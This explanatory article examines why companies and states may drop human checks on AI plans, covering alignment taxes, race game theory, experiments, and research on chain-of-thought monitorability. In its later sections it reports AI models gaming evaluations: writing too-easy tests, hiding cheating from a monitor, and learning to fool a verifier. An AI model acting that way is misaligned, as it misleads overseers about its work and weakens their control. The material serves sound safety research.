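# Competitive pressure to drop human checks on what AI systems do

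## What does it mean to restrict an AI to plans that humans can check?

A human-checkability requirement is a rule that an AI system carrying out instructions may act only on plans or reasoning that a person can examine and judge before or while the system acts. Following the rule makes a system slower, more expensive or worse at its work, so a company, army or government with rivals has a reason to drop the rule. Writers on AI safety considered this problem early on. For example, Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a set of notes for an online reading group, suggests research on whether AIs that people oversee would compete directly with AIs that nobody oversees, and how the overseen ones would do.

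Suppose a retailer hands its supply chain to an AI system, which forecasts demand, picks suppliers, books freight and sets the stock in each warehouse. The system proposes moving a third of the company's orders to eleven new suppliers and emptying one warehouse, and forecasts that this will cut costs by 6 percent. The plan depends on several thousand interdependent estimates. The head of logistics reads it and finds no mistake, but she cannot explain why it should work. She could approve it because the system's earlier plans turned out well, but a rule that humans must be able to check the plan requires her to reject it and ask for one she can follow, even though that plan might save only 4 percent.

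### An executor that describes its plan first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this kind of machine in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he sorted powerful AIs into "castes". In Grace's summary, an oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly in pursuit of distant objectives. The retailer's system is a genie, or AI executor. It carries out the instructions of a principal (the person or body it works for) rather than pursuing goals of its own. These categories don't require superhuman intelligence. Grace points out that an AI with an ordinary office job would count as a sovereign if it worked autonomously.

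Bostrom also considered giving a genie a preview function, so that it describes what it will do before doing it. The AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described the full cycle in a discussion attached to *Task-directed AGI*, a page on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. People give the AI a short-term objective, and it describes its plan and the probable consequences. People check them, the AI acts, and people look at the results and make their next request. The AI can also ask its user questions halfway through a task, although this helps only if it recognises that something is ambiguous.

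Bostrom thought there was little difference between a genie and a sovereign, and the retailer could move from one to the other without replacing any software, just by having the system stop for approval less often. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who works on AI alignment, argued for roughly that in the same Arbital discussion. A genie needs a person for every medium- or long-term decision, which he expected to become impractical quickly. People would need AI help to make those decisions, that help would require more human decisions, and the human effort could grow exponentially. He proposed instead a system that predicts what the person would say and acts on the prediction, consulting the real person only occasionally. If the predictions are accurate, he argued, such a system fails catastrophically only where the original genie would have failed too.

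Yudkowsky doubted that such predictions would be good enough. He thought it much easier to build a machine that makes a burrito with few side effects, and reports any large ones for checking, than one that correctly predicts what people would think of the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. Yudkowsky (2015) also answered that Christiano's claim holds "so long as nothing goes wrong". The human can go wrong too, because somebody who answers one question in a hundred has not followed the other ninety-nine, and may answer differently from somebody who has.

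Neither man had a system to test, so their exchange doesn't establish how often an executor has to ask. It does show that the pressure is to ask less and predict more, because that is the easy way to keep a human in the process. But a plan that the machine only predicts a person would approve does not meet the requirement, because no person has judged it.

### Result, plan, action, reasoning

The head of logistics could check four things. The easiest is the result. At the end of the quarter, she looks at whether the shelves stayed full and costs fell. Companies supervise much human work this way. But this check comes after any damage, and a plan can produce several good quarters while leaving the retailer dependent on a single port. A strict requirement therefore does not let a check of results replace the other three.

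Checking the plan is the core of the requirement. It means judging, before the system acts, what it plans to do and what results it predicts. Access to the plan is not enough. Monday's proposal fails this check because the head of logistics cannot judge the plan, even though she can see every line of it.

She could instead approve each action, one purchase order or freight booking at a time. This works well when a single step can do the harm by itself, such as a payment to an unknown account, but badly when the harm comes from many actions combined. Each order to the new suppliers may look reasonable even though the orders together create the dependence on one port. On a strict reading, then, approving actions one by one meets the requirement only if the person can also see the plan they belong to.

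Finally, she might check the reasoning that led to the plan. This also meets the requirement, and it is often possible with current AI systems because many write their reasoning down.

### Written reasoning and how far it can be trusted

A language model produces text in small pieces, each depending on the text before it. Developers found that models do better on hard problems if they write out intermediate steps before answering. These written steps are called the chain of thought. In the retailer's case, they might fill several pages as the model compares suppliers, identifies one that has missed deliveries, tries a different route and recalculates the stock.

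This text is useful to an overseer because the model uses it to reach its answer, with later steps building on earlier ones. An explanation written afterwards may have little to do with how the model got there. Even so, the text is an imperfect record of the process. The model also does a lot of internal computation between one piece of text and the next that is never written down, and it can leave out a consideration that influenced its answer or include a step that made no difference.

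Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell, from a model's reasoning and actions, what it is doing and why. It depends on the overseer as well as the model. Clumsy, abbreviated notes that include the consideration that decided the matter may be easier to monitor than pages of fluent English that omit it. In the Arbital discussion, Christiano remarked that the human ability to judge a strategy should mean the ability of humans working with other AIs. For example, a second system could go through the planner's reasoning and flag the two paragraphs that matter. This is compatible with the requirement as long as the head of logistics can judge those paragraphs herself. If the second system only tells her that the plan is fine, she has to trust it as well as the planner.

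### When approval is only a signature

A firm can restrict its AI to plans that humans can check and still not check them. Its head of logistics might receive a plan four minutes before a meeting and just click "approve". For the check to be real, she must understand the plan well enough to find a serious fault, have time to look for one, and be able to reject the plan without risking her job. The firm could test whether its checks are real by slipping in a few plans with known faults and counting how many she stops.

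Even a diligent reader may learn little from a preview. Grace considers a genie that mostly understands its owner's values but has some part of them wrong. The genie has to summarise, because the future is too complicated to describe fully in a short conversation. The details that would ruin the outcome are probably subtle, since the genie already gets the blatant ones right, and the owner will notice them only if the genie points them out. It can do that only when it suspects that a detail might bother the owner but is not sure. If it doesn't know which part of the owner's values it has wrong, it leaves the harmful details out of the preview.

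Grace was writing about machines that could reshape the world, but the same difficulty arises with a plan for something smaller, such as a supply chain. Suppose the retailer once promised a town that it would keep its warehouse open, and nobody told the system. The summary will cover costs and deliveries, which the system has learned that managers care about, but closing the warehouse will appear only as a line in an appendix, with no mention of the promise. The head of logistics can catch the problem if she knows about the promise and reads the appendix, which is one reason to have plans checked by someone who knows the business and has time to read them in full.

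One of the unsolved problems Arbital lists for building a safe genie is how to have an AI explain things to people without also having it search for whatever explanation scores best with them. If developers train a system on whether people approve its plans, they reward persuasive explanations as well as good plans, and the two can look alike to the person approving them. A high approval rate is then poor evidence that anyone is checking the plans.

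### What checking costs, and in what form

The checkability cost is whatever performance, money or time a principal loses by using only plans that humans can check. For the retailer, it includes the two percentage points lost by choosing a plan that someone could understand over the one that nobody could.

Most of the literature uses a broader term, alignment tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* dates the first recorded use to an August 2019 talk by Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* explains that the term covers the extra money, developer time and computing needed to make sure a system is aligned, compared with building one that is not, as well as any lost performance. An aligned system is, roughly, one that tries to do what its principal wants. Alignment only partly overlaps with checkability, since a manager might be unable to follow a perfectly aligned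 planner's plans, or might see at once that she should refuse a badly aligned planner's very clear ones. A measurement of the alignment tax is therefore only indirect evidence about the burden of restricting an AI to checkable plans.

This restriction can make an AI system less competitive in any of the three ways that *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes. The system might do the relevant tasks worse (performance), cost more to build or run (cost), or arrive later (date). If the retailer's system waits until Thursday for a signature, the delay affects performance, because Kokotajlo counts speed as part of it. Date refers to when the system itself is ready. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, expected any careful project to finish later because of the extra code and testing and the shortcuts that the builders cannot take.

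Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team when he wrote *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, divided these taxes in nearly the same way and added a method of converting one into another. If the safer model scores lower on some task, its owner can often make up the difference by using more computing on each answer, for example by running the model twice and keeping the better attempt. That doubles the running cost, so Leike calls it a tax of 100 percent. If a tenth of all tasks need four attempts, he puts the tax at 40 percent, although counting only the extra attempts, as in his first example, gives 30. The conversion has limits, because more attempts will not help the head of logistics read faster. Grace thought the human was more likely to be the bottleneck, since a daily check-in might add little delay, but requiring a person to understand every internal decision would slow everything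 down.

The alignment tax can also be zero or negative. According to LessWrong, developers facing no tax have no reason to deploy an unaligned system, while those facing the maximum tax must choose between an unaligned system and no useful system at all. Leike reports that alignment training sometimes raised models' scores, and that most of OpenAI's customers preferred the trained models to raw ones of similar size because raw models are hard to direct. Measurements would be needed to tell whether the benefits of readable plans and readable reasoning also offset their drawbacks.

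How much a given disadvantage matters depends on what rivals are competing over. Kokotajlo illustrates this with scenarios that he does not offer as forecasts. If the first project to reach some threshold takes everything, a system that is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it arrives a hundred days late. In an economy that AI transforms over decades, the arrival date hardly matters, and small differences in price and performance add up. In a long political struggle between a few powers, the quality of the AI advice matters more than its price. He adds that if the gains from sacrificing what people value are small, only extremely intense competition is worrying. Leike thought that even a tenfold or hundredfold performance tax might be acceptable for AI systems that a laboratory uses for its own alignment research, which face hardly any market competition.

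### Who can drop the requirement

Developers, deployers and governments each have some control over whether AI executors stay checkable. A developer, the company that builds a model, decides whether the model reasons in text that people can read. A deployer, the firm or public body that uses the model, decides whether anyone reads that text and whether a plan waits for approval. A deployer can drop its own checks at any time, but it cannot restore readable reasoning that the developer has removed. A government can bind both by law, though it has limited power over foreign developers.

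Developers, deployers and governments each worry about different rivals. A developer watches other developers, and a retailer watches other shops. An army, which is also a deployer, has to consider an enemy that may act faster than its officers can read, and a government has to consider other countries that might attract the industry with looser rules. So we have to ask separately, for each of them, whether the decision to keep the check is really theirs and who would gain an advantage over them if they kept it.

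## Why would rivals drop checks that they would all prefer to keep?

A retailer might want people to keep checking its AI system's plans, know that its competitors want the same, and still drop the checks along with everyone else. This is a race to the bottom, in which each rival lowers its safeguards because the others have done so, or might, until all of them have less protection than they would prefer. People who make this argument often conflate two causes. A firm may drop its checks because other people would bear most of the harm, or because a rival would otherwise take its customers. These causes call for different remedies, so this section considers a single firm first and then adds a rival.

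### The keep-or-drop condition

Suppose a firm is deciding whether people should go on checking its AI executor's plans. If it stops, it gains an amount g, in money saved and orders won. It also accepts an added chance p of some serious harm H. The firm would pay only a share of that harm, a, through lawsuits, fines and repairs, and other people would bear the rest. Finally, it gives up the trust premium m, which is the extra price or custom it gets because buyers know that someone checks its AI. A firm that cares only about money keeps the checks if

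p·a·H + m ≥ g

In an example with invented figures, dropping the checks adds a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage. The firm would pay a fifth of that, so its expected bill is $20 million. Adding the $30 million trust premium makes the checks worth $50 million to the firm. Dropping them is worth $80 million, so it drops them, even though the expected damage to everyone is $100 million. If the firm had to pay 60 percent of the damage, its expected bill would be $60 million, the checks would be worth $90 million, and it would keep them. The decision changes when the firm's share reaches one half.

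A firm's share of an accident's cost can be low because no company can pay out more than it has. A firm worth $2 billion can pay at most a fifth of the cost of a $10 billion accident, whatever a court orders. For this reason, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, expected companies to give too little weight to the worst accidents. They also pointed to harms that are hard to attribute to any one company, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online.

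The firm also has to guess p, the added chance of an accident, and this is getting harder. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. It also says that evidence about AI risks is slow to emerge and difficult to assess. In the example, the firm would keep its checks if it put p at 2.5 percent or more. But an estimate of 1 percent would be hard to disprove, and a manager who wants the $80 million has a reason to believe it.

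Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, didn't find it plausible that companies are driven only by profit. They assumed this anyway to study a bad case, since the other motives of people at AI companies mostly push towards more care. They also warned that the assumption can be self-fulfilling, because people who expect their competitors to care only about profit may start to behave that way themselves.

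### When the answer depends on the rival

Much of the gain from dropping checks may be business taken from rivals, so its size can depend on what they do. Suppose there are two retailers, and the entire $80 million gain is business that moves from a retailer that keeps its checks to one that drops them. Dropping them still costs $50 million in expected bills and lost trust. If only one retailer drops its checks, it gains $30 million overall and its rival loses $80 million. If both do, neither takes business from the other, and each is $50 million worse off than if both had kept their checks.

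Each retailer still does better by dropping its checks, whatever the other does. If the rival keeps its checks, dropping them brings $30 million instead of nothing. If the rival drops its checks, doing the same limits the loss to $50 million instead of $80 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose instead that customers are reluctant to switch, and a retailer has to spend $40 million on discounts to win them over. A retailer that drops its checks alone now loses $10 million, so it will keep them if it expects its rival to do the same. If it expects the rival to drop them, it still prefers to drop its own. In this situation, known as an assurance game or stag hunt, the retailers can settle on keeping their checks, but they can also get stuck without them.

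| This retailer | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps | keeps | 0 | 0 |
| drops | keeps | +30 | −10 |
| keeps | drops | −80 | −80 |
| drops | drops | −50 | −50 |

*Result for this retailer in millions of dollars, compared with both keeping their checks. All figures are invented.*

According to Askell and colleagues, a company cooperates if the expected value of doing so is higher than that of defecting, given how likely it thinks the other company is to cooperate. In the assurance game, with the figures in the table, a retailer keeps its checks only if it is more than 75 percent sure that its rival will do the same. Two retailers that are each 70 percent sure of the other will both drop their checks, although neither wanted to. In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust is enough, because a retailer does better by dropping its checks even if it is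 certain that its rival will keep checking.

Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, and the other four are changes in the payoffs: a better result when both cooperate, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for one that defects alone, and a worse result when both defect. These changes also affect how much trust is needed. If a retailer that kept its checks alone in the assurance game lost $60 million instead of $80 million, each retailer would have to be only a little over 50 percent sure that the other would keep its checks. A retailer could reduce this loss without any agreement with its rival, for example by signing long contracts so that fewer customers could leave at once.

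The two games therefore need different remedies. In an assurance game, each firm may only need to show the other convincingly that it still checks its AI's plans. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change what the firms stand to gain or lose, perhaps by making them pay for more of the harm. Rivals who meet repeatedly can also punish each other for dropping checks, which can make a prisoner's dilemma more like an assurance game.

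It is hard to tell which game real AI companies are playing, because their payoffs are not public. Much depends on how much a company gains by being first, since it has less reason to give up safeguards for speed if that gain is small. Askell and colleagues note that an early company can secure scarce researchers, data and customers, but that latecomers can copy its research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists think latecomers often do better. Askell and colleagues say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

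### A race in which a disaster ruins everyone

Rivalry alone can lead firms to drop their checks, even if they have to pay for all the harm they cause. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and a disaster is equally bad for every team, including the one that caused it.

Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If enmity is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team regards a rival's success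 as no better than a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about that much to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the runner-up values that success at 1 − e, so staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as

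s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing its lead, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more.

For example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.4 without being overtaken, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If it chose 0.5, the runner-up could win with a safety level of just under 0.3. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.3 to the runner-up, compared with 0.25 for staying behind, so it would cut its precautions and overtake. Both would prefer the leader to be safer, but the leader would then lose its lead.

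Enmity strongly affects how safe the leader can be. With the same lead, a leader facing enmity of 0.2 could be completely safe, while one facing enmity of 1 could maintain a safety level of only 0.2. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how high enmity might look between states, where officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Companies can try to lower enmity. Askell and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first.

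Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out how the danger depends on the number of teams and on what the teams know. Suppose that enmity is 1 and that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, so that the gap between the best and worst possible teams is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution. Their formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
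|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble. This finding is compatible with the advice that rivals should be open with each other to build trust, because the two concern different information. The finding is about knowing how capable teams are, while a firm in an assurance game needs to know whether its rival still checks its AI. A company could let outsiders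 confirm that people review its system's plans without revealing how good the system is. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach.

The model has a single finish line and one winner, and each increase in safety reduces speed by the same amount. It fits a few laboratories racing towards one breakthrough better than it fits retailers, who pay for human checks every day and never reach a finish line. Askell and colleagues thought that AI development might also have no finish line, with companies continually trying to stay ahead. They argued that the pressure to cut safeguards would remain in such a race, especially if the leaders were close together.

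*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises later work by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, who model two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can go on racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back, which is another reason not to treat ignorance as a safeguard. The same paper describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which an industry split among more firms spends more of its resources on speed, similar to the earlier result about the number of teams.

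### How people behave in an artificial race

These models assume that players calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how real people behave. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved the company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and also paid more that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2.

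The winner of a race could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from it. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Over nine rounds, the expected length of a race, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each if the maximum risk was 10 percent, but only 27 if it was 60 percent and 7 if it was 90 percent. So in the two riskier groups, both players could expect to earn much more if both always played Safe than if both always played Unsafe. But the temptation to play Unsafe was still strong, because a single Unsafe move was enough to beat a rival who never made one, and over nine rounds it carried at most a 10 percent chance of a setback.

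Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. A figure caption in the paper reverses this difference, but the table of averages is clear. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that people's general taste for risk would affect how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and it differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect.

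The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players tended to follow their rivals. The odds that someone chose Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, depending on which other factors the analysis included. But in the type of analysis they had planned in advance, which accounts for each pair's overall tendency to play Unsafe, the figure fell to about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs that played Unsafe often throughout.

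There is even weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title that falling behind drives unsafe development. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the analysis left out the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices.

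The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from competition. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI accident could hurt many other people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) notes that experiments of this kind apply to real AI development only as far as their assumptions do. The experiment does show that people will take large risks to win a race, even when both players would be better off if neither took them.

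Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, provides longer and less controlled evidence. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 games they ran between 2020 and 2024. Two teams playing governments and two playing technology companies compete to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In each turn, the teams commit to their moves without seeing the others', and they can keep their research secret. A team that deploys the most advanced AI rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. If any team's AI is unsafe, the story ends badly.

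No team in these games delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the organisers explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. The players knew about the danger, and in at least 39 of the games some of them had expert knowledge of AI or its governance. Teams playing companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but often put most of their own research into making AI more capable and rushed to work on safety near the end. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to develop the AI jointly. The organisers then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity chose to cheat.

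In almost every game, at least one team advocated for safety. Games in which players paused before the most advanced stage often avoided a catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought such pauses were perhaps less realistic.

The game's design may explain part of this behaviour. The three organisers, who helped to create the game, deliberately built it so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. It also has set victory conditions and a last turn, and a team that waits on that turn has no later one in which to benefit. The organisers also judged the results of the players' moves and wrote up the games from memory, with completed record forms for only 17 of the 43. The games are therefore weak evidence of how often a real company would delay, but better evidence that knowing about a danger does not stop people from racing towards it, since so many of the players knew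 about it.

### Why some industries keep their safeguards

Drug companies still test their products properly even though reaching the market early is worth a great deal to them, so competition doesn't always destroy safeguards. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, legal liability and customers make companies in established industries bear more of the consequences of their failures. Companies still compete on speed, but these forces keep safety from falling below a level that most people accept. In the keep-or-drop condition, they increase both the share of the harm that the firm pays for and the trust premium.

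In 2019, they thought these forces were weaker for AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex AI system is, so they may not pay more for a safer one. Regulators face a similar problem and may write rules that are too strict or too lax. Many of the people a system might harm are not its customers, such as a defendant whom a court's risk-scoring software rates unfairly. Rapid progress makes these problems worse because courts and regulators may not catch up in time.

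Companies have nevertheless adopted some safeguards without being forced to. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the race to the bottom, in which competitors only remove safeguards. But most such measures are still voluntary, only a few jurisdictions have started to turn them into law, and publishing a plan costs much less than delaying a product. Some experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, doubted that companies would keep acting on good intentions. One expected competition to push firms to release models even when they knew that very large harms were probable. Another suggested that developers could police each other through a jointly owned insurance company.

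Industries have tried policing themselves before, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes, Responsible Care in the chemical industry and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them. The nuclear institute has the stronger reputation. They suggest that government backing may explain the difference. Responsible Care has no such backing, whereas the nuclear institute works under an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can keep watch on the scheme and punish companies in ways that hurt. A nuclear company that keeps its safeguards therefore has some assurance that its competitors will keep theirs.

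## How much does it cost to keep an AI checkable?

A firm deciding whether to keep its checks weighs them against g, the amount it would gain by dropping them. The retailer's $80 million was invented, but researchers have measured parts of the real cost. They report how much extra computing the checks use or how much they lower the AI's scores. Most of their tests use maths, science and programming problems rather than supply chains, and the checker is often a second AI model instead of a person. A firm racing a rival also needs to know how much time it would lose, which depends on whether it can make up the loss with more computing or has to wait for a person to read the AI's work.

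### A smaller model that reasons for longer

A developer can get better answers by training a larger model or by letting a model write more reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares these options. OpenAI trained a family of models, giving the largest about a hundred times as much initial training as the smallest, and then gave them all the same further training on maths, science and coding. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared the models where they scored equally well on difficult tests.

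OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can perform as well as a larger model that reasons briefly, and be easier to monitor. A larger model does more computation for each piece of text, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down. The smaller model has to write out more of its thinking, which takes more computing overall. OpenAI calls this extra computing the "monitorability tax".

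Keeping an AI checkable can also mean accepting a lower score. Suppose a firm has already decided to use more computing power on each answer. It could let its large model reason for longer, or switch to a small model that reasons for much longer. The small model would be slightly less capable but much easier to monitor.

OpenAI used 13 evaluations to measure monitorability. In some of them, researchers changed the model's task, for example by adding a hint, and tested whether an AI monitor could tell from the reasoning that the change had affected the answer. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. A firm that gave up readable reasoning would therefore lose a useful way to monitor its models.

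The size of the tax depends on which models a firm is choosing between, so no single percentage can describe it. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the results for one medium-sized model did not fit with the others, possibly by chance. OpenAI's comparison also left out waiting time. A small model that writes ten pages may finish later than a large one that writes one, and some customers will care more about the wait than the computing bill.

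OpenAI tried asking models follow-up questions about their answers, such as whether they had used a hint, and gave the monitor the new reasoning as well. This generally improved monitoring, though OpenAI calls the results preliminary. A firm could limit the extra cost by asking such questions only about plans that look suspicious.

### Saving money by cutting the reasoning short

Developers have a reason to shorten a model's reasoning, because every word of it takes computing power. They could save more by moving reasoning out of the text, for example through recurrent depth, which passes a model's internal state through the same layers several times before it writes anything. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) measured how much readability is lost through such savings and how much of it a developer can recover.

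Researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to reach correct answers with less reasoning. Another AI model graded the reasoning from 0 to 4, based on whether it contained every necessary step and whether a person could follow it without help. On graduate-level science questions, the average grade fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

The researchers then trained the shortened model again, this time rewarding reasoning that made its answer predictable. The model tried each question several times, and each attempt earned a reward based on

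ln(probability of the answer after its own reasoning ÷ average probability of that answer after the reasoning from all the attempts)

If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning but 0.2 on average, the result is ln 4, or about 1.4. Vague reasoning that fits any answer equally well gets no reward. The reward doesn't depend on any particular monitor's output, so the model has no specific monitor to learn to fool.

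On the science questions, this second round of training recovered 56 percent of the lost grade and kept 80 percent of the savings in text. On competition maths problems, it recovered only 24 percent of the loss and kept 72.5 percent of the savings. Developers can therefore recover some readability without returning to the full length, but how much they recover for the text they add back varies a lot between subjects. The grades came from an AI, so they are only indirect evidence of what a person could follow.

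In another experiment by Anwar and colleagues, as a model's reasoning became more readable, its work also improved. They first trained a small model to pass visible programming tests while hiding its cheating from a monitor. It cheated 86 percent of the time, and the monitor caught 1.4 percent of the cheating. After retraining with a similar reward, it cheated 27 percent of the time, the monitor caught 37 percent of the cheating, and the share of problems it solved properly rose from 11 to 49 percent. An ordinary model would have less room to improve, because this one started out cheating on most problems.

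Readability might also decline just because models get better. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave unfinished reasoning from 12 models to much weaker models and recorded how often the weaker ones reached the right answer. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to be a little less useful to them, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model came eleventh out of 12 on this measure, but Kimi K2 Thinking, third in accuracy, came first. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also found only a weak relationship between capability and monitorability, whose direction varied by model and subject. Better performance doesn't seem to require less readable reasoning, but developers can't count on reasoning staying readable.

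### Answers that a weaker checker can verify

An earlier experiment measured how much accuracy is lost by keeping a model's solutions checkable. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and they made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

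Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model, which they called the prover, together with a much smaller model called the verifier. The prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier when it played a helpful role, and for wrong solutions that fooled the verifier when it played a sneaky role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on examples that included the latest wrong solutions, so the prover had to find new ways to fool it.

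By the end of this training, contractors could judge the model's helpful solutions about as well as those it had written beforehand. But its accuracy had risen only half as much as it did when the researchers rewarded correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the final scores at 60 percent for the checkable model and 80 percent for the model rewarded only for correctness.

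Leike's method of converting a lower score into extra computing gives a rough idea of how serious this gap is. If the checkable model tried each problem twice and its errors were independent, at least one attempt would be right 84 percent of the time. Twice the computing would then close the gap, as long as a checker could pick out the right attempt. But models often repeat their own mistakes, so closing it would probably take more computing than that.

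Kim and Lee reduced the loss by separating solving from explaining. They trained one model, the solver, solely to get the right answer. A second model, the translator, then rewrote the solution so that a weak verifier could check it, while keeping the solver's answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0 percent of the time and the translator 56.9 percent. A model trained by a method similar to the 2024 one scored 22.3 percent.

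This is encouraging, but Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test the translations on people. They also note that their version of the earlier method did not let the model reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of that method's low score.

With a translator, the head of logistics would receive a clear argument for the plan, written after the system had chosen it. She could use that argument to judge the plan, but she would learn little about why the system chose it. A plan that depends on several thousand interdependent estimates may also have no short explanation, unlike grade-school maths problems, which have short, clear solutions.

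### Rewarding only the steps that an overseer approves

A model can write clearly and still follow a strategy that nobody understands. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prevent this during training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model tries many courses of action, and training strengthens those that end in a high score. This also strengthens the early steps that made the score possible, even if nobody can see the point of them.

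MONA, developed at Google DeepMind, stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It changes what the system learns to maximise at each step:

| Method | What each step aims for |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Reward now + expected later rewards |
| MONA | Reward now + overseer's approval |

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be, made without seeing the outcome. The system can still learn long plans, but training encourages only steps that make sense to the overseer in advance. Training therefore includes the requirement that humans can check the system's steps, but this doesn't guarantee that the finished system will always meet it. MONA also doesn't address a single bad step that looks good to the overseer.

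Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA in three settings. In the first, a Gemini model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, earning rewards when the program passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were too easy. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. With MONA, it wrote better programs, though its measured score was lower.

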